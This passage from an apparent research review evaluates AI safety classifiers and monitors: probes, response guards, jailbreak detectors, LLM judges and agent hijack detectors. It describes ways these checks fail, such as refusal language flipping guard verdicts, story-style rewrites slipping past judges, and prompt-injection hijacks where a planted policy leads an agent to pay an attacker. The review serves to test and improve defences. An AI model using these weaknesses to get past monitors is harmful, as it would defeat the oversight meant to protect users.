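$$\log\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{harmless})}+\sum_g n_g(x)\log\frac{P(g\mid\text{malicious})}{P(g\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

Each sequence adds a fixed amount of evidence, and the baseline ignores how the sequences fit together. Its accuracy was still between 84% and 100%, with most combinations above 95%. The probes therefore don't need to represent harm in any deeper way to reach high accuracy on these datasets. But word counts include dangerous words as well as formatting, so the baseline doesn't show that the useful features were superficial.

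The next experiment tested whether the probes detect harm or only the form of a prompt. GPT-4o rewrote the malicious prompts to ask for something harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their form as well.

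Together with the study's tests on unfamiliar malicious datasets, these experiments cover all four combinations of form and harm. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and datasets:

| | Form of the malicious training prompts | A different form |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 98.6–100% (original test data) | 0–43% (prompts from other datasets) |
| Harmless | 8–37% (cleaned) | 83–100% (cleaned and paraphrased) |

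The probes do well when form and harm agree and badly when they don't, which is what one would expect from a detector of form. The cleaned prompts count as harmless, so an accuracy of 8% means that the probe falsely flagged 92% of them. (One caption in the paper describes this as high accuracy on malicious content, but the paper's own discussion makes clear that the errors are false alarms.)

The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Probes that applied a different classifier to the activations failed on the cleaned prompts in much the same way.

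Some of the false alarms may instead have been caused by odd wording. GPT-4o was instructed to replace harmful terms with words that look or sound similar, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and neither training dataset contained many phrases like that. The paraphrasing step may have made the prompts more natural as well as changing their form. Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the malicious originals in the same way, so the cell for malicious prompts in a different form relies on other datasets, which also differ in topic.

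Training on only two datasets, one for each label, made the probes unusually likely to learn the shortcut. The results are good evidence that this way of training produces probes that detect form, but weaker evidence that probes can't learn anything better. In this study, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 15% or 42% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench, depending on its training data. Fomin's probe on the same model was trained on many more datasets, including the closely related HarmBench but not AdvBench, and it caught 91% of the AdvBench prompts.

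The language models themselves had the information that the probes failed to use. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on two harmless and two malicious datasets. The study doesn't report their accuracy on the cleaned prompts, so it is unclear how well they would have done on the test that the probes failed.

### Features whose weight depends on one dataset

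Wang and colleagues changed the text, whereas Fomin looked inside the trained classifier. For this analysis, the classifier reads sparse-autoencoder features and gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Fomin compared that weight with $w_j^{(-i)}$, the weight the same feature gets when dataset $i$ is left out of training. The lowest ratio is the feature's coefficient retention:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

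If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, stays near 1.9 in most rounds and drops to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.15. A negative value means the weight changed sign. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less.

Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The Llama share depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a feature as a shortcut. It would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

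Eight of the 14 Llama shortcut features respond about equally often to malicious and harmless prompts. The other six respond at least 1.5 times as often to malicious ones, so a developer who checked only these response rates would not have suspected them. They look useful until a particular dataset is removed. One of them kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

A feature with low retention may still be relevant to harm. Six of the shortcuts depend on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a secret password. Without Mosscap, even a feature that correctly recognises such attempts would lose its weight, because the classifier would have almost no examples to learn it from. Retention can also be low when two features carry similar information, since leaving out a dataset may shift weight from one to the other without changing the classifications much.

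Fomin then ablated the 14 Llama shortcuts, removing their contribution. Mean AUROC on held-out datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts fell by 0.1 point, from 0.867 to 0.866. (Fomin calls this figure pooled in the main text but identifies it in an appendix as the mean over those datasets.) Some individual datasets changed more, with AUROC rising 2.8 points on Deepset and falling 2.4 on jayavibhav. On Gemma, setting all 22 shortcuts to zero raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

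If these features had caused the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing, removing them should have narrowed it noticeably. Fomin attributes the small change to other features compensating, and so does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The sparse autoencoder has 131,072 features, so many could act as substitutes. The removed features were also less informative to begin with. On average, knowing whether one fired gave less than half as much information about the label as knowing whether a stable feature fired. The ablation can't separate these explanations or show whether a larger group of shortcuts matters.

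The projection experiment removed more. Fomin took the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify a prompt's source dataset and projected them out. As a control, Fomin did the same with ten random sets of 16 directions:

| Directions removed | Change in overall LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 16 that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| 16 random ones, average of ten sets | −0.02 (±0.13) |

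Any projection deletes some information, but in the control, removing random directions barely lowers performance. The 1.75-point loss therefore comes from what the chosen directions contain. The chosen directions also hold 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for a random set of the same size. This means the directions that indicate where a prompt came from partly overlap with those the probe uses to recognise attacks.

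Removing the strongest features helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of e-mail attacks, which suggests that dataset-specific information had been causing some of the probe's errors there. On InjecAgent, accuracy fell by 34.4 points. InjecAgent contains only planted attacks, so a direction that identifies the dataset may also identify a real kind of attack. When a dataset has only one label, projecting out such a direction can remove evidence of harm along with information about the source.

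Fomin describes the overlap as consistent with the two signals being entangled, but not as proof that one causes errors in the other. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, makes the more general point that reading a signal from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. A prompt's source is easy to detect in Fomin's data, but the misuse classifier might still ignore much of that information.

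Fomin uses retention mainly to explain individual alarms. A feature's ordinary contribution to a prompt's score is its activation times its weight. Fomin multiplies this by the feature's retention, $r_j$, to reduce the contribution of features that depend on one dataset. The adjustment changed the 20 most influential features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

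### Refusals in the training data of response guards

The evidence so far comes from classifiers that read prompts or an agent's tool outputs, or from a benchmark of true and false answers. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied guards that judge a model's response together with the prompt. They began by counting labels in two public training datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. These are the counts for responses to harmful prompts:

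| | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 21,286 | 43,074 |
| Refusals | 10,651 | 19,750 |
| Refusals labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusals labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

The pattern results from how developers build such datasets. They often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Each label may be correct, but a response can contain both refusal language and harmful content, and the WildGuardMix examples don't train a guard to check for harm once it has detected a refusal.

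Feng and colleagues found that guards can mistake a harmful response for an unharmful one when the response also contains refusal language. Adding such language changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of all harmful responses in the WildGuard test set. The rates for two guards trained on GR-Train were 21.7% and 16.0%. WildGuard-7B had caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses before the language was added, so it then missed more than half of those it had caught.

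Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0, or on a dataset derived from it, had failure rates of only 5.6% and 4.9%. Adding text without any refusal produced rates of 5.3% and 3.6% respectively, so refusal language had little effect of its own on them. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse. Some explain why a request is dangerous and others offer help with something safer, so a guard trained on them has to learn more than one way for a response to be safe.

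The comparison suggests that varied training data helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A cleaner test would train the same guard on WildGuardMix with and without the extra responses. The problem also extends beyond the two audited datasets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed what their training data contains, had failure rates between 6.0% and 18.1%, and smaller versions generally did worse than larger ones.

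Feng and colleagues also propose a repair that works by internal removal. It leaves the guard's weights unchanged and learns an on-off switch for each attention head and each neuron, the small components that make up a language model's layers. The switches $M$ minimise

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{\text{corr}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{corr}}(M)+\lambda_{\text{sc}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{sc}}(1-M)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{sparse}} .$$

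The first term rewards the components left on for reproducing the guard's normal verdicts. The second rewards the components switched off for reproducing its mistaken verdicts, which should gather whatever causes the mistakes in that group. The third keeps the group small. The constants $\lambda_{\text{corr}}$, $\lambda_{\text{sc}}$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. For each guard, the team used 300 examples of the failure, along with examples of normal behaviour, and then permanently disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

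The team repaired seven guards, leaving out the two with Aegis-based training because they had little to repair. These are the averages on the WildGuard test set:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 16.39% | 3.44% |
| F1 for harmful responses | 75.26 | 74.96 |
| Recall for harmful responses | 71.63% | 76.70% |

The repair also lowered the failure rate on data from other sources, from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis 2.0 test set and from 17% to 4% on a third dataset, BeaverTails. Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal. After the repair, they recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%. The parts of a guard that cause the mistake are therefore at least partly separate from those that recognise refusals.

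But recall rose while F1 stayed level, so precision must have fallen. Precision calculated from the paper's figures fell for all seven guards, from about 80% to 74% on average. The smallest Llama Guard changed most, and its false-positive rate on the test set rose from about 6% to 12%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from guards flagging more responses of every kind. Comparing failure rates before and after the repair, with thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms, would show how much.

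### Products that recognised the attack but not the harm

Removing a jailbreak's disguise is also a form of feature removal. The harmful request remains, and a classifier that detects the harm itself should recognise it more easily. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared requests with and without the disguise using BELLS, a benchmark for systems that screen prompts rather than responses. The products they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and later versions may behave differently.

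BELLS contains 330 plainly worded harmful requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and more than 4,000 versions of harmful requests in jailbreak formats. Two of the five specialised products did far better on the disguised requests:

| System | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
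| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4, instructed to classify | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the paper's summary of results. The order used here matches the paper's separate breakdown of plain requests by kind of harm, in which LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detected none of the requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

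In a test using only known jailbreaks, either product would have looked like a moderately good detector of harmful prompts. The results on plain requests show that it was mostly detecting the jailbreak format. Mariaccia and colleagues concede that both products focus on jailbreaks, so the results don't show that either fails at its intended job, but a company using one as its only misuse classifier would have missed nearly all direct requests for harmful help.

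GPT-4, given only a few lines of instruction, did about equally well with and without the disguise. It had a slight advantage because the researchers used it to produce the initial labels, although people reviewed the borderline and harmful ones. Other general-purpose models, which had no part in the labelling, also detected most of the plain requests.

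## Do judgements of AI responses survive a change of style or source model?

Responses to the same harmful request can contain the same instructions but look very different. One model might write a numbered list that ends with a warning, another a long essay, and a third a scene in which a character explains the steps. A classifier trained mostly on the first model's replies may miss the same instructions in the other two.

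Some kinds of harm are also easier to recognise than others. Harsh and colleagues found that 14 guard models caught 78% of prompts about suicide and self-harm on average, but only 43% of threats. Llama Guard missed 19% of the explicit harms and 83% of the implicit ones. Some of the gap between self-harm and threats may reflect the labels, because the categories come from different datasets. People labelled the self-harm examples, while most of the threats were labelled using an automatic toxicity score. These results are for prompts. For responses, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* finds judges less reliable when the criteria are subjective.

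### The same answers in three other styles

Eiras and colleagues tested whether judges give the same verdict on a response when only its style changes. They used four judges: WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B released with the benchmark HarmBench. They randomly drew 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples from the 300 request-response pairs in JailbreakBench, each labelled by majority vote of three people.

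The team then had Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, rewrite every response as a bulleted list, in a formal news style and as a story, instructing it to keep the meaning, keywords and information. Rewriting could still have removed the harmful details, so the team had people label the new versions without seeing the judges' original labels. The new labels matched the original ones for 99% of the news versions and all of the others.

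Each cell gives the share of harmful responses that the judge missed, followed by the share of harmless ones that it flagged:

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

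Lists made little difference, and if anything the judges did slightly better on them. Stories tripled the HarmBench judge's misses, from 6 of the 50 harmful responses to 18. That increase is too large to put down to chance. WildGuard went from one miss to six, which could be chance in a sample this small. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 12 points, but its table shows a rise of 10 points, to 12%.)

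Three of the judges also flagged fewer harmless responses when the responses were written as stories, so part of the change is a general shift towards labelling responses "safe". WildGuard missed five more harmful responses but falsely flagged three fewer harmless ones, and a lower threshold might recover most of the loss. The HarmBench judge missed twelve more harmful responses and falsely flagged only four fewer harmless ones, so its accuracy fell from 83% to 75%.

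### Responses from different models

Restyling a response changes only its style, but responses from different models differ in many ways at once, and judges make different errors on them. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on responses from five models. The GPT judge's agreement with the human labels was especially low on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard flagged many more harmless answers than the GPT judge did.

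A much larger audit from 2026 collected 6,642 human-verified labels and examined shifts in the model that wrote the response, the kind of jailbreak used, and the harmful behaviour requested. For the first two shifts, the researchers built a set of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and jailbreak, so guessing would be right half the time.

Many judges did little better than that. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. The HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to requests without a jailbreak, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. The effect of a jailbreak depended on which model wrote the response, so a tester could not measure the effects of jailbreak and model separately and add them up. Accuracy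 also varied widely between behaviours and between categories of harm.

Changing the threshold did not restore performance. The judge JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the jailbreak. With a ranking that close to random, no threshold separates harmful from harmless responses well.

The way the researchers selected the responses probably explains some of this. According to an appendix, they kept only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had rated positive. This would have removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to classify. It also means that a judge that agreed with StrongREJECT on every response would flag the whole balanced set and score exactly 50%. The results therefore describe how judges perform on responses that StrongREJECT had already rated positive, rightly or wrongly. They are relevant to jailbreak research,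 which counts such responses as successes, but they don't mean that judges do no better than chance on ordinary traffic.

The researchers propose several remedies. They selected the 41 of 100 behaviours that judges labelled most accurately, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a caption gives the starting figure as 53%). Selecting behaviours this way makes some improvement inevitable, and 70% is still low. The researchers also released 971 difficult examples for testing new judges, and they recommend collecting several responses that a judge flags before concluding that a jailbreak has worked.

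Taking a vote among judges helped less than one might hope. On some behaviours in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, so the choice of judge can change a result.

### How a harm rate of 10% becomes 16%

Researchers often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's responses are harmful. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 70 of the harmful responses and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. More than half of the flagged responses are therefore harmless, and the estimated harm rate is 16% when the true rate is 10%.

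In general, if $\pi$ is the true rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the judge reports on average

$$q = R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi).$$

With these error rates, the judge overestimates the rate of harmful responses when the true rate is below 25% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 25%. It would label about 10% of responses harmful for a model that never gave a harmful response.

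Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use the same formula to show what happens to comparisons. If two models have true rates that differ by $\Delta\pi$, the reported rates differ by

$$\Delta q = (R-F)\,\Delta\pi .$$

The judge in the example shrinks every difference between models to 60% of its true size, but still ranks them correctly, apart from sampling error. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by $R-F$, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order.

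The best judge for comparing models may not give the best estimate of a single model's harm rate. In one example, two judges of safety violations were tested on 1,000 responses with a true violation rate of 8.3%. The first has the higher $R-F$, 0.61 against 0.49, so it preserves more of the difference between two models. But it flags 19.6% of the responses, while the second flags 11.6%, which is closer to the true rate.

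### When the error rates differ between models

The formula for differences assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for every model. The table shows three imaginary models, with the judge making different errors on the third because it writes in an unfamiliar style:

| Model | True harm rate | Judge's recall | Judge's FPR | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 10% | 16% |
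| B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |

Model C gives twice as many harmful responses as model A but appears safer. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong figure more precise.

The same thing can happen when the judge's overall accuracy is equal for both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the judge's estimates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

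Style alone could produce a gap this large in reported harm rates. If 10% of a model's responses were truly harmful, the HarmBench judge's error rates in the style experiment imply that it would label 28.6% of the responses harmful in their original form and 19.0% when they were written as stories. A developer could mistake that drop for a one-third reduction in harmful responses. The exact figures are uncertain because the error rates come from only 50 responses of each kind.

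Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory examples, in which earlier researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Such errors can also distort comparisons of jailbreaks. In one case from the 2026 audit, the jailbreak with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

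If the error rates are known, a tester can reverse the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a set of human-labelled responses and then computing

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q-F}{R-F}.$$

For model A, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 10%, which is correct. But applying model A's error rates to model C gives 3.3%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 12%. With model C's own error rates, the formula gives 20%.

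Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, although the judges marked exam answers as right or wrong instead of looking for harm. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an $R-F$ of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In the worse of the two subjects studied in detail, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The correction divides by $R-F$, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, so it is riskiest when the judge is weak.

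Each model therefore needs its own human labels, which can be expensive. If 10% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 harmful ones. A recall of 70% estimated from those 30 would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each jailbreak method, which few studies do.

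### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Most of these failures come from fairly small judges, so a stronger model with better instructions might avoid them. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Style Over Substance*. They found that most newer safety judges barely changed their verdicts when only the tone changed, although a few changed more, and that clearer grading instructions helped.

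Giving judges more context is only a partial solution. Seeing the request helps a judge understand a response written in code, but the judges in the 2026 audit already received the request along with the response. Larger guard models are not necessarily better either. In the tests by Harsh and colleagues, which covered only prompts, a guard model's size had almost no relation to its recall.

LLM judges' verdicts agree fairly well with human labels, but the resulting harm rates can still be far off. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts, which matched their labels on 90.8%. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones, so the measured harm rate was 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from the annotators. If the true rate had been 10%, the same error rates would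 have given a measured rate of about 22%.

All 43 false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the topic, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. Feng and colleagues found the opposite mistake in guards that treat refusal language as a sign of safety. The *SARSteer* judge would rate a model that explains its refusals as more dangerous than one that refuses in a single sentence.

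Other studies give a similar picture:

- For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human evaluators called 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The totals are close, but totals can hide errors in both directions that cancel out.
- The researchers behind *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91% of 80 responses when it judged whether a response was unsafe, and on 79% of 104 when it judged whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary responses may be higher.

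GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no longer among the strongest models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer ones as judges of answer quality, not harm. Adding fake citations to the answers changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that generates text, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts when the answers were rewritten in an angry tone. These figures can't be applied to safety judges, because an angry answer may be worse, but tone doesn't affect whether instructions are dangerous. They show that a more capable model can still be sensitive to style.

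Stronger judges and clearer instructions probably reduce the problem, but developers can't assume that they remove it. Developers still need to measure the judge's errors on responses from the models they are comparing.

### When people disagree about harm

All of these measurements treat human labels as correct. People agreed almost perfectly in the style experiment, but other responses are less clear. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters sorted 240 responses into refusals, harmful answers and ambiguous or partly harmful ones, then discussed every disagreement. Even then, only 132 were clear enough to compare with a judge's yes-or-no verdict. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those (78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (77%).

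The sample included extra responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so it has a higher share of unclear cases than a random sample would. Still, leaving these cases out makes the test easier, and a judge in use has to classify them too.

Some disagreement comes from vague definitions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of forbidden political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly be allowed, and the other seven were borderline. Two careful annotators could label answers to those seven differently, and it would take a more precise rule to show that either was wrong. A majority vote gives such an answer a single label but hides the disagreement.

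Errors in the human labels can also lower a good judge's measured recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and annotators recognise all of them but also mark 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. They then label 145 responses harmful, 45 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 that are harmful, so its measured recall would be 69%. Using that figure to correct a harm rate would add the annotators' error to it.

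Testers can keep ambiguous responses in a separate category and calculate the harm rate with and without them. If 80 of 1,000 responses are clearly harmful and another 60 are partly harmful, the rate is 8% under a narrow definition and 14% under a broad one. A three-point difference between two models would then mean little unless it appeared under both definitions.

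## Do alarms stay usable when misuse is rare, tools are new or models are updated?

A classifier's error rates, even when measured on the right kind of text, don't determine how many of its alarms will be correct. The judge in the earlier example was wrong about more than half of the responses it flagged, even though one response in ten was harmful. Misuse is probably much rarer than that in most products.

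### Precision when misuse is rare

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all screened items is harmful. A classifier with recall $R$ correctly flags $R\pi$ of all items, and with a false-positive rate (FPR) of $F$ it wrongly flags $F(1-\pi)$. Its precision is therefore

$$P=\frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi+F\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Here is what a classifier with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 2% does with 100,000 items:

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
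|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | 7,273 | 1,818 | 80% |
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and so is its AUROC, because recall and the FPR are each calculated within one class.

The formula is easier to use when rewritten in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}.$$

An alarm from this classifier multiplies the odds of harm by $0.80/0.02=40$. At a prevalence of 1 in 11, the odds go from 1:10 to 4:1. At a prevalence of 1 in 100, they go from 1:99 to about 0.4:1, so an alarm is more likely to be false than true.

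When misuse is rare, reducing false alarms improves precision more than catching more misuse does. At 1% prevalence, raising recall from 80% to 100% increases precision from 29% to 34%, while halving the false positive rate increases it to 45%. Sending flagged items to a second classifier can help even more. If the second classifier had the first one's original error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would have 94% precision, although recall would fall to 64%. Two classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

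These calculations assume that only the proportions change. If the harmless items in real traffic are easier or harder to classify than those in the test, the FPR changes too.

### Eleven evaluations of trace detectors

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, which they found through targeted searches, so they may have missed others. In test sets with both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the examples. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Eight tested some kind of change in the data, such as new tasks, but six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source.

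The team then ran the missing tests on detectors of its own and on AlignmentCheck, the released monitor that prompts a language model. It used two benchmarks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, describe the first, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all of them:

- 4,000 are ordinary sessions.
- 5,536 are successful hijacks. In one, a lookup of loan fees returns a fake policy, and the agent registers the attacker's address as a payment recipient.
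- 1,500 are failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instruction and refuses it.
- 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless sessions that look suspicious, for example because a colleague asks for a report to go to the company's own audit address.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, provides recorded runs of real agents built on five models from 2024 and early 2025. The main test set has 392 runs without an attack and 2,294 in which the attacker succeeded. The team separately scored another 4,987 runs in which an attack failed.

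### A good ranking with mostly false alarms

For the detectors it trained, the team chose thresholds that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data and kept them fixed. AlignmentCheck has its own rule, which flags a session if the model judges that any step pursues a goal the user did not set. These are the results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for a prevalence of 2%:

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision |
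|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten features, such as session length and observation length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tools | The same, plus how often each tool appears | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | The order of the tools, plus the ten features | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word counts | All text, including planted instructions | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | at least 77% |
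| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | The user's request, tool names and arguments | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The behaviour-and-tools detector, a logistic regression, has an AUROC of 0.879. About half of the test sessions are hijacked, and roughly 80% of its alarms on them are correct. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In 1,000 such sessions, it would raise 203 alarms and catch about 15 of the 20 hijacks.

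The detector's usefulness depends on what happens after an alarm. An analyst who reviews the 203 flagged sessions will find hijacks nearly four times as often as in a random sample. Automatically blocking all 203 would stop 188 legitimate sessions. The 2% hijack rate is an assumption, since nobody in the study measured how often hijacks occur in practice. If the rate were 0.1%, only 0.4% of flagged sessions would be hijacks.

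Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The detector flags 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look suspicious. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% precision is for a test where 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, so a company with a smaller share of them could expect higher precision.

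### When the tools are new

Companies often give their agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure how familiar the tools in a test are with tool coverage, the share of test tool calls that use a tool from the training data:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\sum_{t=1}^{m(\tau)}\mathbf 1[a_t\in\mathcal V]}{\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}m(\tau)} .$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of test sessions, $m(\tau)$ is the number of tool calls in session $\tau$, $a_t$ is the tool used in call $t$, and $\mathcal V$ is the set of known tools, meaning those that appear in the harmless training sessions. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for a known tool and 0 for an unknown one. If a test contains 1,000 calls and 700 use known tools, coverage is 0.7.

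To lower coverage without changing anything else, the team hid a random selection of AgentDrift's 103 tool names at test time. These are the results with every name visible and with every name hidden:

| Detector | AUROC, coverage 1 | AUROC, coverage 0 | FPR, coverage 1 | FPR, coverage 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
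| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The sequence model ranks sessions better than either regression when all tools are known, but worse than both when all tools are hidden. The order starts to reverse at a coverage between 0.78 and 0.48, so a company could lose the advantage of the more complex detectors once about half of its tool calls use new tools.

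AlignmentCheck needs no training on tool names, but it uses their meaning. Hiding the names lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765 when Llama was the underlying model.

### Inputs that training never reached

The behaviour-and-tools regression falls below the regression that uses behaviour alone, so the tool features must do more than stop helping. When a session has no known tools, every tool count is zero. The detector standardises its features by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation, which turns those zeros into a fixed list of numbers $c$. The score of such a session is

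$$g(\tau)=w_B^{\top}z_B(\tau)+\big(w_A^{\top}c+b\big),$$

where $z_B$ contains the standardised behavioural features, $w_B$ and $w_A$ are the weights for behaviour and tools, and $b$ is a constant.

The part in brackets is the same for every session, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking then depends only on the behavioural weights, which training had fitted alongside the tool counts. On their own, these weights do worse than weights fitted to behaviour alone.

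The fixed part also pushes every session, harmless or hijacked, towards an alarm, which is why the false-positive rate rises so far. When the team held out a whole domain and its tools, the tool term $w_A^{\top}c$ was between 1.65 and 1.90. This multiplies the predicted odds of an attack by about 5 to 7 compared with an average mix of tools. Only 11–15% of training sessions had a tool contribution that large.

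The sequence model has a similar problem. It represents every unknown tool with the same special token, which never appears in training, so the model never learns how to interpret it. In the held-out domains, the tool part of the model scored harmless sessions 6.5 points higher on average than in training, compared with a difference of 0.5 points in the ordinary test.

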